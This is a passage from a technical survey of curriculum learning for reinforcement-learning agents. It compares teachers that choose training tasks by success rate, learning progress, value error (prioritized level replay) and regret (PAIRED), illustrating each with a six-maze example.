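where f is the normal density. For a very weak stimulus Δ is close to 0, and for a very strong one f is, because the learner hardly ever errs. The product is largest at βΔ = 1, where accuracy is F(1), or about 84 per cent. The figure depends on the noise: it falls to 82 per cent for Laplacian noise and 75 per cent for Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values more often.

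In practice, the stimuli should get harder as the learner improves, so that accuracy stays constant. Precision then grows with the square root of training time. If the stimulus strength is fixed and the noise is Gaussian, precision grows more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of time. In simulations, a one-layer network learned fastest at the predicted accuracy. A two-layer network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, or as small or large, also did best at or near that accuracy. The choice of training accuracy changed its test accuracy by around 10 per cent.

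Wilson and colleagues' optimum differs from that of p(1−p) because the two derivations make different assumptions about what practice improves. In the logistic derivation of learnability, each task has its own parameter θ, and a step of a given size raises θ equally for easy and hard tasks. In Wilson and colleagues' model, all stimuli share one precision β, and an increase in β helps in proportion to Δ, which favours easier stimuli. Replacing θ with βΔ in the logistic curve is enough to move the best accuracy from 50 to 82 per cent. The disagreement is not due to the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning, since their optimum also holds in a model of monkeys that learn the dot task from rewards.

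In this model, the learner guesses correctly half the time at Δ = 0, however precise it becomes. A stimulus with 50 per cent accuracy is therefore equivalent to the coin-flip maze rather than the half-learned one. An 85 per cent target makes more sense for sharpening one perceptual skill than for finding a route that random play almost never completes.

Some learners have no best difficulty. Wilson and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner with perfect memory reaches the same conclusions from a given set of examples regardless of their order.

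### Recent theory on the best success rate

Since 2025, work on language models that receive a reward for each correct answer has mostly returned to 50 per cent. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) derives an upper bound on learning efficiency that peaks at 50 per cent accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that samples several answers to each question and scales their rewards by the spread within the group. In its model, the probability of a wrong answer changes at a rate proportional to

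[p(1−p)]^(3/2)

The logistic example gives the same exponent. A gradient step changes θ in proportion to p(1−p), and the resulting change in the success rate carries another factor of p(1−p). Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), leaves p(1−p) raised to the power 3/2. This rate of improvement still peaks at p = 0.5, but it falls off faster than learnability on either side. At p = 0.1, learnability is 36 per cent of its maximum and the rate of improvement is 22 per cent of its own. If the answer checker makes one kind of error more often than the other, the best success rate shifts but remains intermediate.

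These results do not settle whether a student learns more from each success on a harder problem. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), weighting problems by p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate, is best if the useful part of the gradient is equally strong at every difficulty, because the weights then only need to reduce noise. If the useful part is stronger on harder problems, the weight becomes p(1−p)^α with α above 1, and its peak moves to 1/(1+α). With α = 3, the teacher would concentrate on problems the student solves 25 per cent of the time. *Don't Let Gains FADE* recommends concentrating on hard problems early and moving towards medium ones as success rates rise.

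The experiments favour success rates near the middle of the range, with some complications. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) compared target success rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for a small language model on Countdown, a number puzzle, and 0.5 worked best. However, the teacher had to predict the success rates. With the other two targets, its predictions were less accurate and more of the batch consisted of problems that the model always or never solved. The test therefore compares target settings for an imperfect predictor rather than true success rates. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cites an experiment in which questions that a model solved at least 75 per cent of the time brought much smaller gains than questions it solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time. This result counts against a target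 of 85 per cent for language models.

A teacher that predicts p from a task's description can also predict 0.5 for a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks that look alike, a problem that *Goldilocks RL* (2026) analyses. If half of a group of mazes are mastered and the rest are impossible, the average success rate is 0.5, which gives a learnability of 0.25, but every maze in the group has a learnability of 0. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains the teacher to predict how much the outcomes vary between attempts at the same question.

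### Following the change in performance

Learning progress measures the change in a student's success rate on a task, so the teacher doesn't need to know which success rate is best. If a student solved a task 40 per cent of the time last week and 55 per cent this week, its learning progress is 0.15, and the teacher should keep offering the task. Once the student stops improving, the teacher should move on, whether the success rate is 100 per cent or 50 per cent.

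Advocates of learning progress wanted robots to avoid activities they can't learn. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, argue that a robot that seeks out large prediction errors or uncertainty can get stuck where noise or hidden variables make learning impossible. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, make the same criticism of Goal GAN's window. The coin-flip maze never leaves that window, even though the expected change in its success rate is 0.

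Most of these teachers use the absolute value of the change. In the slipping maze, the success rate has fallen from 1 to 0.3, a change of −0.7. A teacher that looked for the largest positive change would avoid this maze just when the student needed to practise it. The absolute value, 0.7, gives it a high priority. With exact measurements, the signals rank the six mazes as follows:

| Maze | p(1−p) | p(b−p) | Absolute change in p |
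|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-learned | 0.25 | 0.25 | Positive while practice helps |
| Solvable but not yet solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Slipping | 0.21 | 0.21 | Up to 0.7, depending on the period compared |

None of the signals distinguishes the unsolved maze from the impossible one. Learning progress also gives no reason to start a new task, because the student must practise a task before any change can appear. The teachers therefore reserve some practice for random tasks.

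### SAGG-RIAC: regions of a goal space

Baranes and Oudeyer's method, SAGG-RIAC, lets a robot choose its own goals, such as positions for its hand. It scores each attempt by competence, typically the negative squared distance between the goal and the point the robot reached. An attempt that ends close enough to the goal scores 0. This score gives the teacher more information than a record of success or failure, because it distinguishes a miss by one centimetre from a miss by ten.

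The teacher divides the goal space into regions. To calculate a region's interest, it splits the most recent attempts there into an older and a newer half, adds up the competence in each half, and divides the absolute difference between the two sums by the total number of attempts. When a region has accumulated a set number of goals, the teacher tries many random ways of cutting it in two. It keeps the cut with the highest product of the two parts' sizes and their difference in interest, to separate regions where the robot is learning from regions where it is not.

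The next goal typically comes from one of three sources:

- In 70 per cent of cases, the teacher picks a region with a probability that rises with its interest and draws a random goal inside it.
- In 20 per cent, it draws a goal from the whole space.
- In 10 per cent, it picks a region by interest and sets a goal near the one where the robot did worst.

Baranes and Oudeyer use the absolute change because damage to the robot's body can lower its competence, and the robot should then return to check whether it can recover the skill. In experiments on reaching with an arm, walking on four legs and controlling a fishing rod, the robots learned more efficiently with this method than with random goals.

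### Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, applied learning progress to a fixed list of tasks. The teacher faces what statisticians call a bandit problem: it repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it must discover, and here the payoffs also change as the student learns. The payoff r of a task is the change in the student's score since it last practised that task. The simplest version keeps a running average for each task,

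Q ← αr + (1−α)Q

where α sets the weight of the newest change. It usually picks the task with the largest absolute Q and sometimes picks one at random. Two other versions fit a straight line to several scores and use its slope, and a fourth stores recent changes for each task, draws one at random from each store, and picks the task with the largest draw.

The researchers first taught a network to add numbers of up to nine digits. When both numbers shared one maximum length, the versions with absolute values beat the best hand-made curriculum. Using the absolute value improved almost every version, which suggests that returning to forgotten tasks helped. But when the two lengths varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive.

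Matiisen and colleagues also trained an agent in Minecraft to reach a target through rooms separated by walls and lava, with five stages from one room to four. An agent that practised only the last stage made no progress, and one that sampled all five uniformly learned slowly. The teacher did about as well as a hand-made schedule, and the paper reports learning an order of magnitude faster than with uniform sampling. Each curve averages only three runs. Following the steepest learning curve is also short-sighted, and *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience* (2024) reports cases in which the method fails even though a good order of tasks exists.

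### The cost of measuring change

Learning progress is the difference between two noisy estimates. Suppose the teacher counts successes in 10 attempts at the coin-flip maze and later in another 10. The standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) ≈ 0.22

This standard deviation is more than twice a real improvement of 0.1. A student whose success rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 would appear to have got worse about a quarter of the time. To reduce the standard deviation to 0.05, the teacher would need 200 attempts in each set, and the student would keep changing during those attempts.

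Taking the absolute value makes the problem worse, because chance rises and falls no longer cancel. With 10 attempts in each set, the coin-flip maze has an average signed change of 0 but an average absolute change of about 0.18. A half-learned maze on which the student had gained 0.1 would average about 0.19, so the teacher could hardly distinguish the two.

The running-average version of Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning reduces this error by averaging changes before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative changes partly cancel in Q. With α = 0.1, noise from the coin-flip maze gives Q a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.71 for a single change. But a student that gains 0.1 over 10 attempts improves by 0.01 per attempt, so the noise is still about five times the signal.

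### ALP-GMM: learning progress in a continuous space

ALP-GMM, the method Portelas and colleagues propose, extends learning progress to environments with continuous settings, such as the height and spacing of obstacles. A student may never see the same settings twice, so the teacher compares each result with that of the most similar earlier environment:

ALP = |r_new − r_old|

Here r_new is the total reward of the latest episode and r_old is the reward from the nearest settings the student has tried before. The rest of the method turns these scores into a choice of environments:

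1. The teacher tries random settings to collect initial scores.
2. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the last 250 settings and their scores. It tries between 2 and 10 clusters and keeps the number that best balances fit against complexity.
3. For 80 per cent of episodes, it picks a cluster with a probability proportional to its average score and draws new settings from it. The other 20 per cent are random.
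4. It periodically refits the clusters as new results arrive.

The comparison uses all earlier results, so the teacher can detect when a student has lost a skill it learned long ago. But each score comes from just two episodes, and the teacher takes the absolute value before any averaging. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate p is constant, the two outcomes differ with probability 2p(1−p). Expected ALP is then twice the learnability, and the coin-flip maze gets the highest possible score for an unchanging student. The nearest earlier environment may also differ in difficulty, in which case the score includes that difference.

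The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker with a denser reward for moving forward. A track counted as mastered if the student's total reward exceeded 230. The table gives the percentage of test tracks that the standard walker mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs. The researchers raised the maximum obstacle height in training, which added more impossible tracks, but kept the test tracks the same.

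| Teacher | Height up to 3 | Height up to 4 | Height up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| RIAC | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Random | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

RIAC is the older region-splitting method behind SAGG-RIAC. Covar-GMM uses clusters similar to ALP-GMM's, but it counts only improvement, not decline, and measures it only over recent results. Its lower scores could mean that using the absolute value of progress helps, but ALP-GMM's longer memory could also explain the gap.

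The advantage varied with the student's body. Most tracks were impossible for a walker with short legs. It mastered the most, over 20 per cent, with a hand-made curriculum that began with easy tracks, compared with 14.9 per cent with ALP-GMM. A larger four-legged walker mastered nearly all the tracks even with random practice. With the standard walker, the hand-made curriculum led for 10 million steps, but performance then declined because the curriculum ended on the hardest tracks and the student forgot the simpler ones.

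In a harder test, 12 settings controlled the hexagonal obstacles, though two of the settings changed only the obstacles' colour. Portelas and colleagues found that after 80 million steps, the four-legged walker had mastered 80 per cent of the test tracks with ALP-GMM and 68 per cent with the hand-made curriculum.

*Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) criticizes ALP-GMM for giving equal weight to changes at low and high levels of performance. A small rise from a very poor reward may not reflect a better policy, so the proposed variant gives more weight to changes at higher rewards.

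None of these walker experiments includes a teacher that ranks tasks by p(1−p). The comparison by Tzannetos and colleagues comes closer, because one of its baselines prioritizes tasks whose predicted value has just risen. This baseline scored 0.46 on the point mass and 0.50 on Karel, where it did worse than random choice. Learnability estimated from the critic scored 0.71 on both. But a rise in the critic's prediction may only mean that the critic has corrected an earlier mistake, and the baseline also doesn't account for falling performance. In the Goal GAN experiments, learning progress measured from actual attempts did about as well as the window.

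Measuring learning progress also requires earlier results from the same task or a similar one. ALP-GMM can find similar tracks by comparing obstacle heights, but when a game builds levels from random seeds, two neighbouring seeds may produce completely different levels.

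## Prioritized level replay: using prediction errors to choose levels

When levels come from random seeds, a teacher can store a seed to reload a level exactly, but it cannot generate a slightly harder version. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) describes a teacher designed for this setting. Prioritized level replay (PLR) scores a level after a single episode by how far the results differed from the critic's predictions, then replays the levels with the largest errors most often.

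The method needs only a simulator that can load a level by its seed, and levels similar enough that practice on one helps with others. It works with any algorithm for updating the student. The idea comes from prioritized experience replay, in which an agent trains repeatedly on stored steps that it predicted badly. PLR instead stores only seeds and scores between updates, and the student replays the chosen level with its current policy.

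### One round of PLR

With a fixed set of training levels, each episode goes as follows:

1. The teacher chooses between a new level and a replay. The probability of a replay equals the share of training levels that the student has already seen, so with 50 of 200 seen, it is 25 per cent. It takes about 1,200 episodes on average to see all 200, and every later episode is a replay.
2. The student plays one episode on the chosen level.
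3. The teacher computes a new score for the level, replaces the old one and records the episode number.
4. The student updates its policy on the collected episodes, from new and replayed levels alike. (A later version, robust PLR, trains only on replays.)

The score starts from the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse a single step turned out than the critic expected:

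δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, V(s_t) is the critic's prediction in state s_t, and γ is the discount factor. The generalised advantage estimate adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode, giving less weight to later ones:

A_t = Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. If λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t is the return from step t minus the critic's prediction. The level's score is the average of |A_t| over all steps of the episode. PPO, which trained the student in these experiments, also uses A_t to set the critic's training target, so |A_t| is the distance between the critic's prediction and that target. Jiang and colleagues therefore also call the score the value loss. They take absolute values because they assume that an error in either direction means there is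 something to learn, and because positive and negative errors would otherwise cancel.

### From scores to probabilities

The teacher ranks the levels by score, with rank 1 for the highest, and combines two probabilities:

P_S(i) ∝ (1/rank_i)^(1/β)

P_C(i) ∝ c − C_i

P_replay = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C

The temperature β controls how strongly sampling favors the top-ranked levels. The second probability depends on a level's staleness, c − C_i, where c is the current episode number and C_i is the number of the episode in which the student last played level i. The coefficient ρ sets the weight of staleness.

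Suppose the student has seen all four levels in a small training set. The table uses the settings from the main experiments, β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, and its last column shows the effect of raising β to 1.

| Level | Score | Episodes since last played | P_S | P_C | P_replay | P_replay if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 5 | 99.9% | 5% | 90.4% | 43.7% |
| B | 0.42 | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 22.6% |
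| C | 0.10 | 25 | under 0.01% | 25% | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| D | 0 | 60 | under 0.01% | 60% | 6.0% | 16.8% |

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the second-ranked level's P_S is 1/1,024 of the first's, however close their scores are. If the student replays A and the new score is 0.30, B moves to the top and gets about 90 per cent of the next draws. Jiang and colleagues report that always picking the highest score tended to work worse than ranking, but at this temperature the two rules differ in only about one score-based draw in a thousand. Most of the variety in the student's practice must therefore come from staleness and from scores that change after each episode.

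Staleness matters because each score reflects how the student performed when it last played the level. Level D may have scored 0 because the student always failed there. Without the staleness term, the teacher would rarely choose D again, even if the student had since learned enough to succeed. With 200 levels and ρ = 0.1, even a level that always scores low is played about once every 2,000 episodes.

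In the experiments, sampling by score alone (ρ = 0) and sampling by staleness alone (ρ = 1) both did considerably worse than uniform sampling. The first result fits the explanation above. The second is harder to explain, because sampling by staleness alone, like uniform sampling, visits all levels about equally often.

### The value correction hypothesis

Jiang and colleagues justify the score with the value correction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, when rewards are sparse, practising on the levels with the largest average value error produces a curriculum that improves both learning speed and performance on new levels. They reason that on levels at the limit of the student's ability, returns keep changing, so the critic's predictions are often wrong. On levels far beyond its ability, the student always fails, and the critic soon predicts this correctly. The error also shrinks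 on levels the student has learned to solve reliably. The teacher should therefore keep choosing levels at the student's limit as the student improves, without any outside measure of difficulty.

We can test this reasoning on the six mazes with a simplified calculation. Assume that the only reward is 1 for success at the end of an episode, that there is no discounting, that λ = 1, and that the critic predicts the success rate p at every step. The error is then 1 − p throughout a successful episode and p throughout a failed one. The expected score is

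p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is twice the learnability, so under these assumptions PLR's expected score ranks levels exactly as p(1−p) does. If the critic predicts some other value v, the expected score is

p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v = p + v − 2pv

The table compares an accurate critic with one that cannot tell the mazes apart and predicts 0.2 for all of them.

| Maze | p | Expected score, critic predicts p | Expected score, critic predicts 0.2 |
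|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solvable but not yet solved | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slipping | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

With an accurate critic, the scores are high for the mazes that the student sometimes solves, as the hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason. The critic's predictions can't be improved, so the errors come entirely from outcomes that vary between attempts. In the coin-flip maze, the expected score is 0.5 whatever the critic predicts, because v cancels out of the formula when p = 0.5.

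A critic that lags behind the student can lower or raise a maze's score. If the student's success rate on a maze has risen from 0 to 0.3 and the critic still predicts 0, the expected score is 0.3, lower than the 0.42 with an accurate critic. The lag helps with the slipping maze, where a critic that still predicts success every time gives an expected score of 0.7. That is the highest of the six mazes if the critic is accurate on the other five.

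As with Goal GAN's window, the teacher eventually replays the coin-flip maze far more than the others. At β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, that maze would take up at least 90 per cent of replays once it was the only one with a score above 0. Jiang and colleagues state that a level's score should fall as the student revisits it, because otherwise the teacher may settle on a few levels. The value error does not meet this condition when the outcome stays random. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) addresses the same problem for stored steps of experience, using priorities based on the ratio of the uncertainty that more data could remove to the noise that would remain. Such a score would fall towards zero for the coin-flip maze, but the teacher would need reliable estimates of both quantities.

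The experiments used λ = 0.95, which makes the score also depend on episode length. If the critic predicts p until the outcome is known, the surprise comes at the last step and is weighted less at earlier steps. The average error is then about 64 per cent of |R − p| in a 20-step episode and 20 per cent in a 100-step episode, where R is the final reward. Two mazes with the same success rate can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of three. The score's match with learnability depends on the simplifying assumptions and is only approximate in practice.

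### Results on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues ran their main tests on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels from seeds. In the easy setting, the student trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and then played unseen levels from the same generator. The researchers ran each method ten times per game. The hard setting used 500 levels, 200 million steps and five runs. The table gives the average return on unseen levels as a percentage of the return with uniform sampling.

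| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Learning-progress teacher | 103.0 | 103.9 |
| mixreg | 113.8 | 110.6 |
| PLR | 128.3 | 135.0 |
| UCB-DrAC | 129.8 | 126.6 |
| UCB-DrAC with PLR | 176.4 | 182.9 |

Mixreg and UCB-DrAC augment the training data but do not change how levels are chosen. UCB-DrAC, which alters the game's images, had the best published result at the time. PLR roughly matched it in the easy setting, and combining the two methods set a new record in 2021.

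The gains varied widely between games. In the easy setting, BigFish alone accounts for about 12 of PLR's 28 percentage points, because its return nearly tripled, from 3.7 to 10.9. The median gain was about 9 per cent, and on Maze the average return was 5.5 with either method. PLR significantly improved the final return or the speed of learning on 10 of the 16 games. BigFish and Dodgeball together account for about two thirds of the combined method's gain.

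The learning-progress teacher was a version of Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning that followed the slope of each level's recent returns. It brought little benefit on average, and in StarPilot the return fell from 26.8 to 19.8. One likely reason is that it must visit each of the 200 levels several times to estimate that level's slope. PLR needs only one episode to score a level, because its critic learns from all levels and can make a prediction even for a new one.

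The researchers chose PLR's hyperparameters by comparing returns on unseen levels of the same 16 games, so the results in the easy setting may look better than they would on other games. They also tuned the learning-progress teacher, so the bias does not favour PLR alone. In the hard setting they kept the same PLR hyperparameters, so the 35 per cent gain there is somewhat stronger evidence.

They also tried other scores, including several that measure how undecided the student is between actions. These helped in some games, such as BigFish, and had no effect or did harm in others, such as Ninja. Jiang's later thesis reports that scoring levels by the average size of the one-step errors δ_t also brought significant, though slightly smaller, gains across the benchmark. None of the alternatives was a success rate or p(1−p), so the experiments do not show whether the critic's errors add anything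 to a simple count of successes. Later measurements found that scores of this kind largely track the success rate.

### An order of difficulty on MiniGrid

Procgen levels have no labelled difficulty, so one cannot tell from the gains there whether the student moved from easier levels to harder ones. Jiang and colleagues checked this on MiniGrid, where they could sort levels by the number of rooms or obstacles, though the teacher had no access to these difficulty labels. In the first environment, the student crosses one to four rooms to reach a goal. In the other two, it must unlock a door to reach an object, and harder levels hide the key under a box, block the door with a ball or add rooms only as distractions.

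In all three environments, the replay probability shifted gradually from easier to harder levels. The main plots each show one randomly selected run, and two other runs followed the same pattern. According to Jiang's thesis, the average return on new levels rose from 0.53 to 0.85 in the easier of the two locked-door environments and from 0.65 to 0.73 in the harder one. In the room-crossing environment, the average return hardly changed (0.80 and 0.81), although the student learned faster. These averages come from only three or four runs.

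In the harder locked-door environment, PLR found no useful curriculum for about the first 4,000 updates. The paper does not explain the delay, but it may come from the way PLR ranks levels. When the student fails almost everywhere, an accurate critic makes only tiny errors, so the order of the scores depends mostly on chance. Because the teacher samples by rank, it still concentrates its replays on whichever level ranks first, even if that level's score is only 0.001. The student needs some successes before the ranking can reflect difficulty.

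### Does PLR work by preventing memorisation?

A student with only 200 training levels can learn to recognise each one and memorise what to do in it. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* that PLR helps mainly by reducing this memorisation. In many implementations, the critic and the policy share most of their network. The shared layers must identify the level to predict returns perfectly on every training level. A very small value error can therefore mean that the network has memorised a level, and PLR makes the student practise less on that level.

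When Garcin and colleagues repeated the comparison on Procgen, sampling by value error improved returns only slightly on training levels and much more on new ones. They conclude that the student generalises better mainly because it memorises less, and only partly because it learns faster. *DRED* (2024), a follow-up, trained a classifier to identify which of 200 levels the student was playing from its network's internal activity. The classifier was right 49 per cent of the time after uniform sampling and 35 per cent after sampling by value error. A teacher that directly avoided recognisable levels reduced this to 19 per cent, but students trained this way did so much worse on the training levels that the loss outweighed the benefit.

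This explanation is compatible with a preference for intermediate difficulty, since mastered levels have small errors under either explanation. It also implies a trade-off in how well the critic should distinguish levels. A critic that cannot tell levels apart may give high scores to mastered ones, as in the last column of the maze table, but one that identifies every level encourages the memorisation that PLR is supposed to prevent.

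If memorisation were the whole explanation, PLR should have no advantage when the supply of levels is practically unlimited, because uniform sampling then rarely repeats a level. Jiang and colleagues tested this in two of the MiniGrid environments. The teacher kept a fixed-size buffer of levels and, once it was full, replaced the stored level least likely to be replayed whenever a new level had a higher score. PLR still beat uniform sampling in both environments, except with a buffer of only 500 levels in the easier locked-door environment. In the harder environment, PLR with 6,000 fixed levels also did better than uniform sampling from all of the roughly 4 billion. These results suggest that the choice of levels itself helps, at least in environments with clear steps in difficulty, though the tests with unlimited levels had only three runs.

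### PLR inside a learned simulator

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) applies PLR where no game engine is available during training. A neural network was first trained on recordings of seven Procgen games to predict the next image and reward. The student then practised entirely inside this simulation. Each "level" in the buffer is a starting image and a number of steps to simulate. Choosing levels with PLR instead of at random raised the return on unseen levels of the real games from 4.11 to 5.78 in Jumper and from 4.62 to 5.41 in Maze, averaged over three runs.

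Their score counts only positive errors, where the outcome was better than the critic predicted. Under the assumptions of the maze calculation, its expected value is p(1−v), or p(1−p) with an accurate critic, so the coin-flip maze still ties for the highest score. But if the student has just lost a skill and the critic still predicts success every time, v = 1 and the score is 0. The slipping maze would then get no priority until the critic's prediction fell, whereas with the original absolute error the student would return to it at once.

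In both versions, the teacher can only choose from the levels or starting images it is given. If one seed in 100,000 produced a suitable maze, PLR would have to try about 100,000 seeds on average to find one.

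## PAIRED: generating environments that maximise regret

A teacher that builds levels itself does not have to find a suitable maze among randomly generated ones. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to place the walls of a maze and rewarded it when one agent failed a maze that another agent had solved. They called the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED) and introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" for the general problem.

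### Environments with open parameters

Let θ be the settings that the designers leave open, so that each value of θ gives one level. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, θ specifies the positions of the start, the exit and the walls on a 13 × 13 grid. In a robot simulation, θ can be extra forces on the joints, which may change at every time step.

A method of environment design is a rule that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over θ. Dennis and colleagues match three such rules to principles from decision theory for choosing when the probability of each situation is unknown. Domain randomisation treats every setting as equally likely, which is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Training against a worst-case adversary corresponds to Wald's maximin principle, which selects the policy with the best worst-case outcome. PAIRED corresponds to Savage's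 minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest shortfall from the best attainable outcome is smallest.

### Why a worst-case adversary builds impossible mazes

A worst-case (minimax) adversary receives the negative of the student's return. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, the adversary's expected reward is −p. Its maximum reward is 0, which it gets by walling off the exit. The same walls work against every student, however skilled, so changing them never increases the adversary's reward. Of the six test mazes, the impossible one and the unsolved one both give it 0, so its reward doesn't favour the unsolved one, which has a solution.

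Regret removes this incentive by subtracting the student's return from the best return that any policy could obtain on the same level:

Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. In a sealed maze both terms are 0, so the regret is 0. A level has high regret only if some policy does well on it and the student does badly.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

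The best attainable return on a newly built maze is unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its return instead. The protagonist is the student. The antagonist has the same kind of network and learns alongside it. The adversary is the teacher, and it shares the antagonist's interest in a large gap between the two agents. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary starts with an empty grid. It places the agent, then the exit, then a wall at each of 50 further steps. A wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so the maze may end up with fewer than 50.
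2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at the maze.
3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. The adversary updates its policy to increase this estimate, and both agents update theirs.

Dennis and colleagues report that using the antagonist's best attempt makes the adversary's reward less noisy, and larger for mazes that are hard but solvable. Their best-performing versions also replaced negative regret estimates with 0.

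The formal algorithm uses the regret as the antagonist's reward and its negative as the protagonist's. The researchers also trained both agents on the ordinary maze reward, and these agents learned to solve longer mazes. They suspect that regret is a noisy reward because it depends on the other agent's luck. However, the agents they tested on unfamiliar mazes had trained on regret, so the paper's two main results come from different versions of the method.

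### The easiest level that the protagonist fails

Dennis and colleagues argue that regret favours levels of intermediate difficulty when faster solutions earn more reward. Regret alone does not have this effect. In their mazes, an agent that reaches the exit after M of T allowed steps receives 1 − 0.9M/T. Suppose T is 250 and the protagonist fails two mazes, a short one that the antagonist solves in 10 steps and a long one that the antagonist solves in 100. The regret is 0.96 on the short maze and 0.64 on the long one, so the adversary earns more by building the short maze. Once the protagonist solves the short maze as fast as the antagonist, the regret on that maze falls to 0 and the adversary must find a harder one.

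In this example, the adversary switches to the long maze before the protagonist has mastered the short one. If the protagonist solves the short maze a fraction s of the time, also in 10 steps, the regret is about 0.96(1 − s), which falls below the long maze's 0.64 when s exceeds about a third. From then on, the adversary gets more reward from the long maze, although the protagonist never solves it and solves the short one at about the rate a teacher using p(1−p) would aim for. The method therefore relies on the protagonist having learned enough from the short maze to solve the long one occasionally.

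The argument fails without a speed bonus. In *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) analyse a chain of states like the corridor with left and right turns, in which every chain is passable and the reward doesn't depend on its length. The best attainable return is then always 1, and the regret is 1 − p. The adversary maximises this regret by making the chain as long as it can, as a worst-case adversary would. A real antagonist is no better at long chains than the protagonist, so both agents fail and the estimated regret is 0. The adversary then has no incentive to lengthen or shorten the chain.

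### What the theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, any policy that minimises the worst-case regret succeeds on every level where success is possible. First, every reward must fall into a success band or a failure band, and the gap between the bands must exceed the spread of rewards within either one. Second, some single policy must succeed on all the solvable levels. The result follows because that policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, whereas a policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap.

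The paper illustrates this with five levels and six policies. One steady policy scores 75 on every level. Each of the other five scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which differs for each policy. If all levels are equally likely, these five average 80 and the steady policy averages 75, so domain randomisation favours a policy that fails on one level. The steady policy's worst regret is 25, while each of the others has a worst regret of 100. In a second example, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its lowest score is one point higher, even though no policy succeeds on the level where the second scores −1.

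The maze reward does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not apply directly to these experiments, though it may still describe what tends to happen in them. A success earns between 0.1 and nearly 1 and a failure earns 0, so rewards for success vary by about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. A smaller speed bonus that kept every success above half the maximum reward would satisfy the condition on the gap and still favour easier levels.

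Another theorem concerns Nash equilibria between the three networks, in which none can gain by changing only its own policy. If the antagonist and the adversary also cannot gain by changing their policies together, the protagonist's policy minimises the worst-case regret. Without this condition, the proof guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

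That guarantee does not ensure that any agent learns. Suppose both agents stand still in every maze and the adversary always seals the exit. Neither agent can gain by moving, because the exit is out of reach, and the adversary cannot gain by opening a path, because neither agent would take it. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The adversary and the antagonist could escape it only by changing together, one opening a path while the other learned to follow it.

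Neither theorem guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) state the same limit for PAIRED's successors in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. Networks trained against each other by gradient steps may cycle or settle on poor policies, and the theorems do not cover the levels the protagonist meets during training.

### Regret on the six mazes

In the six test mazes a success always earns 1, so the true regret is b − p, the best attainable success rate minus the student's own. The estimate also depends on the antagonist. If it succeeds with probability q and makes four attempts, its best return is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴, and the expected estimate is

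1 − (1 − q)⁴ − p

The table compares an antagonist that is only as good as the protagonist (q = p) with one that plays the best possible policy (q = b).

| Maze | True regret | Estimate, equal antagonist | Estimate, best antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
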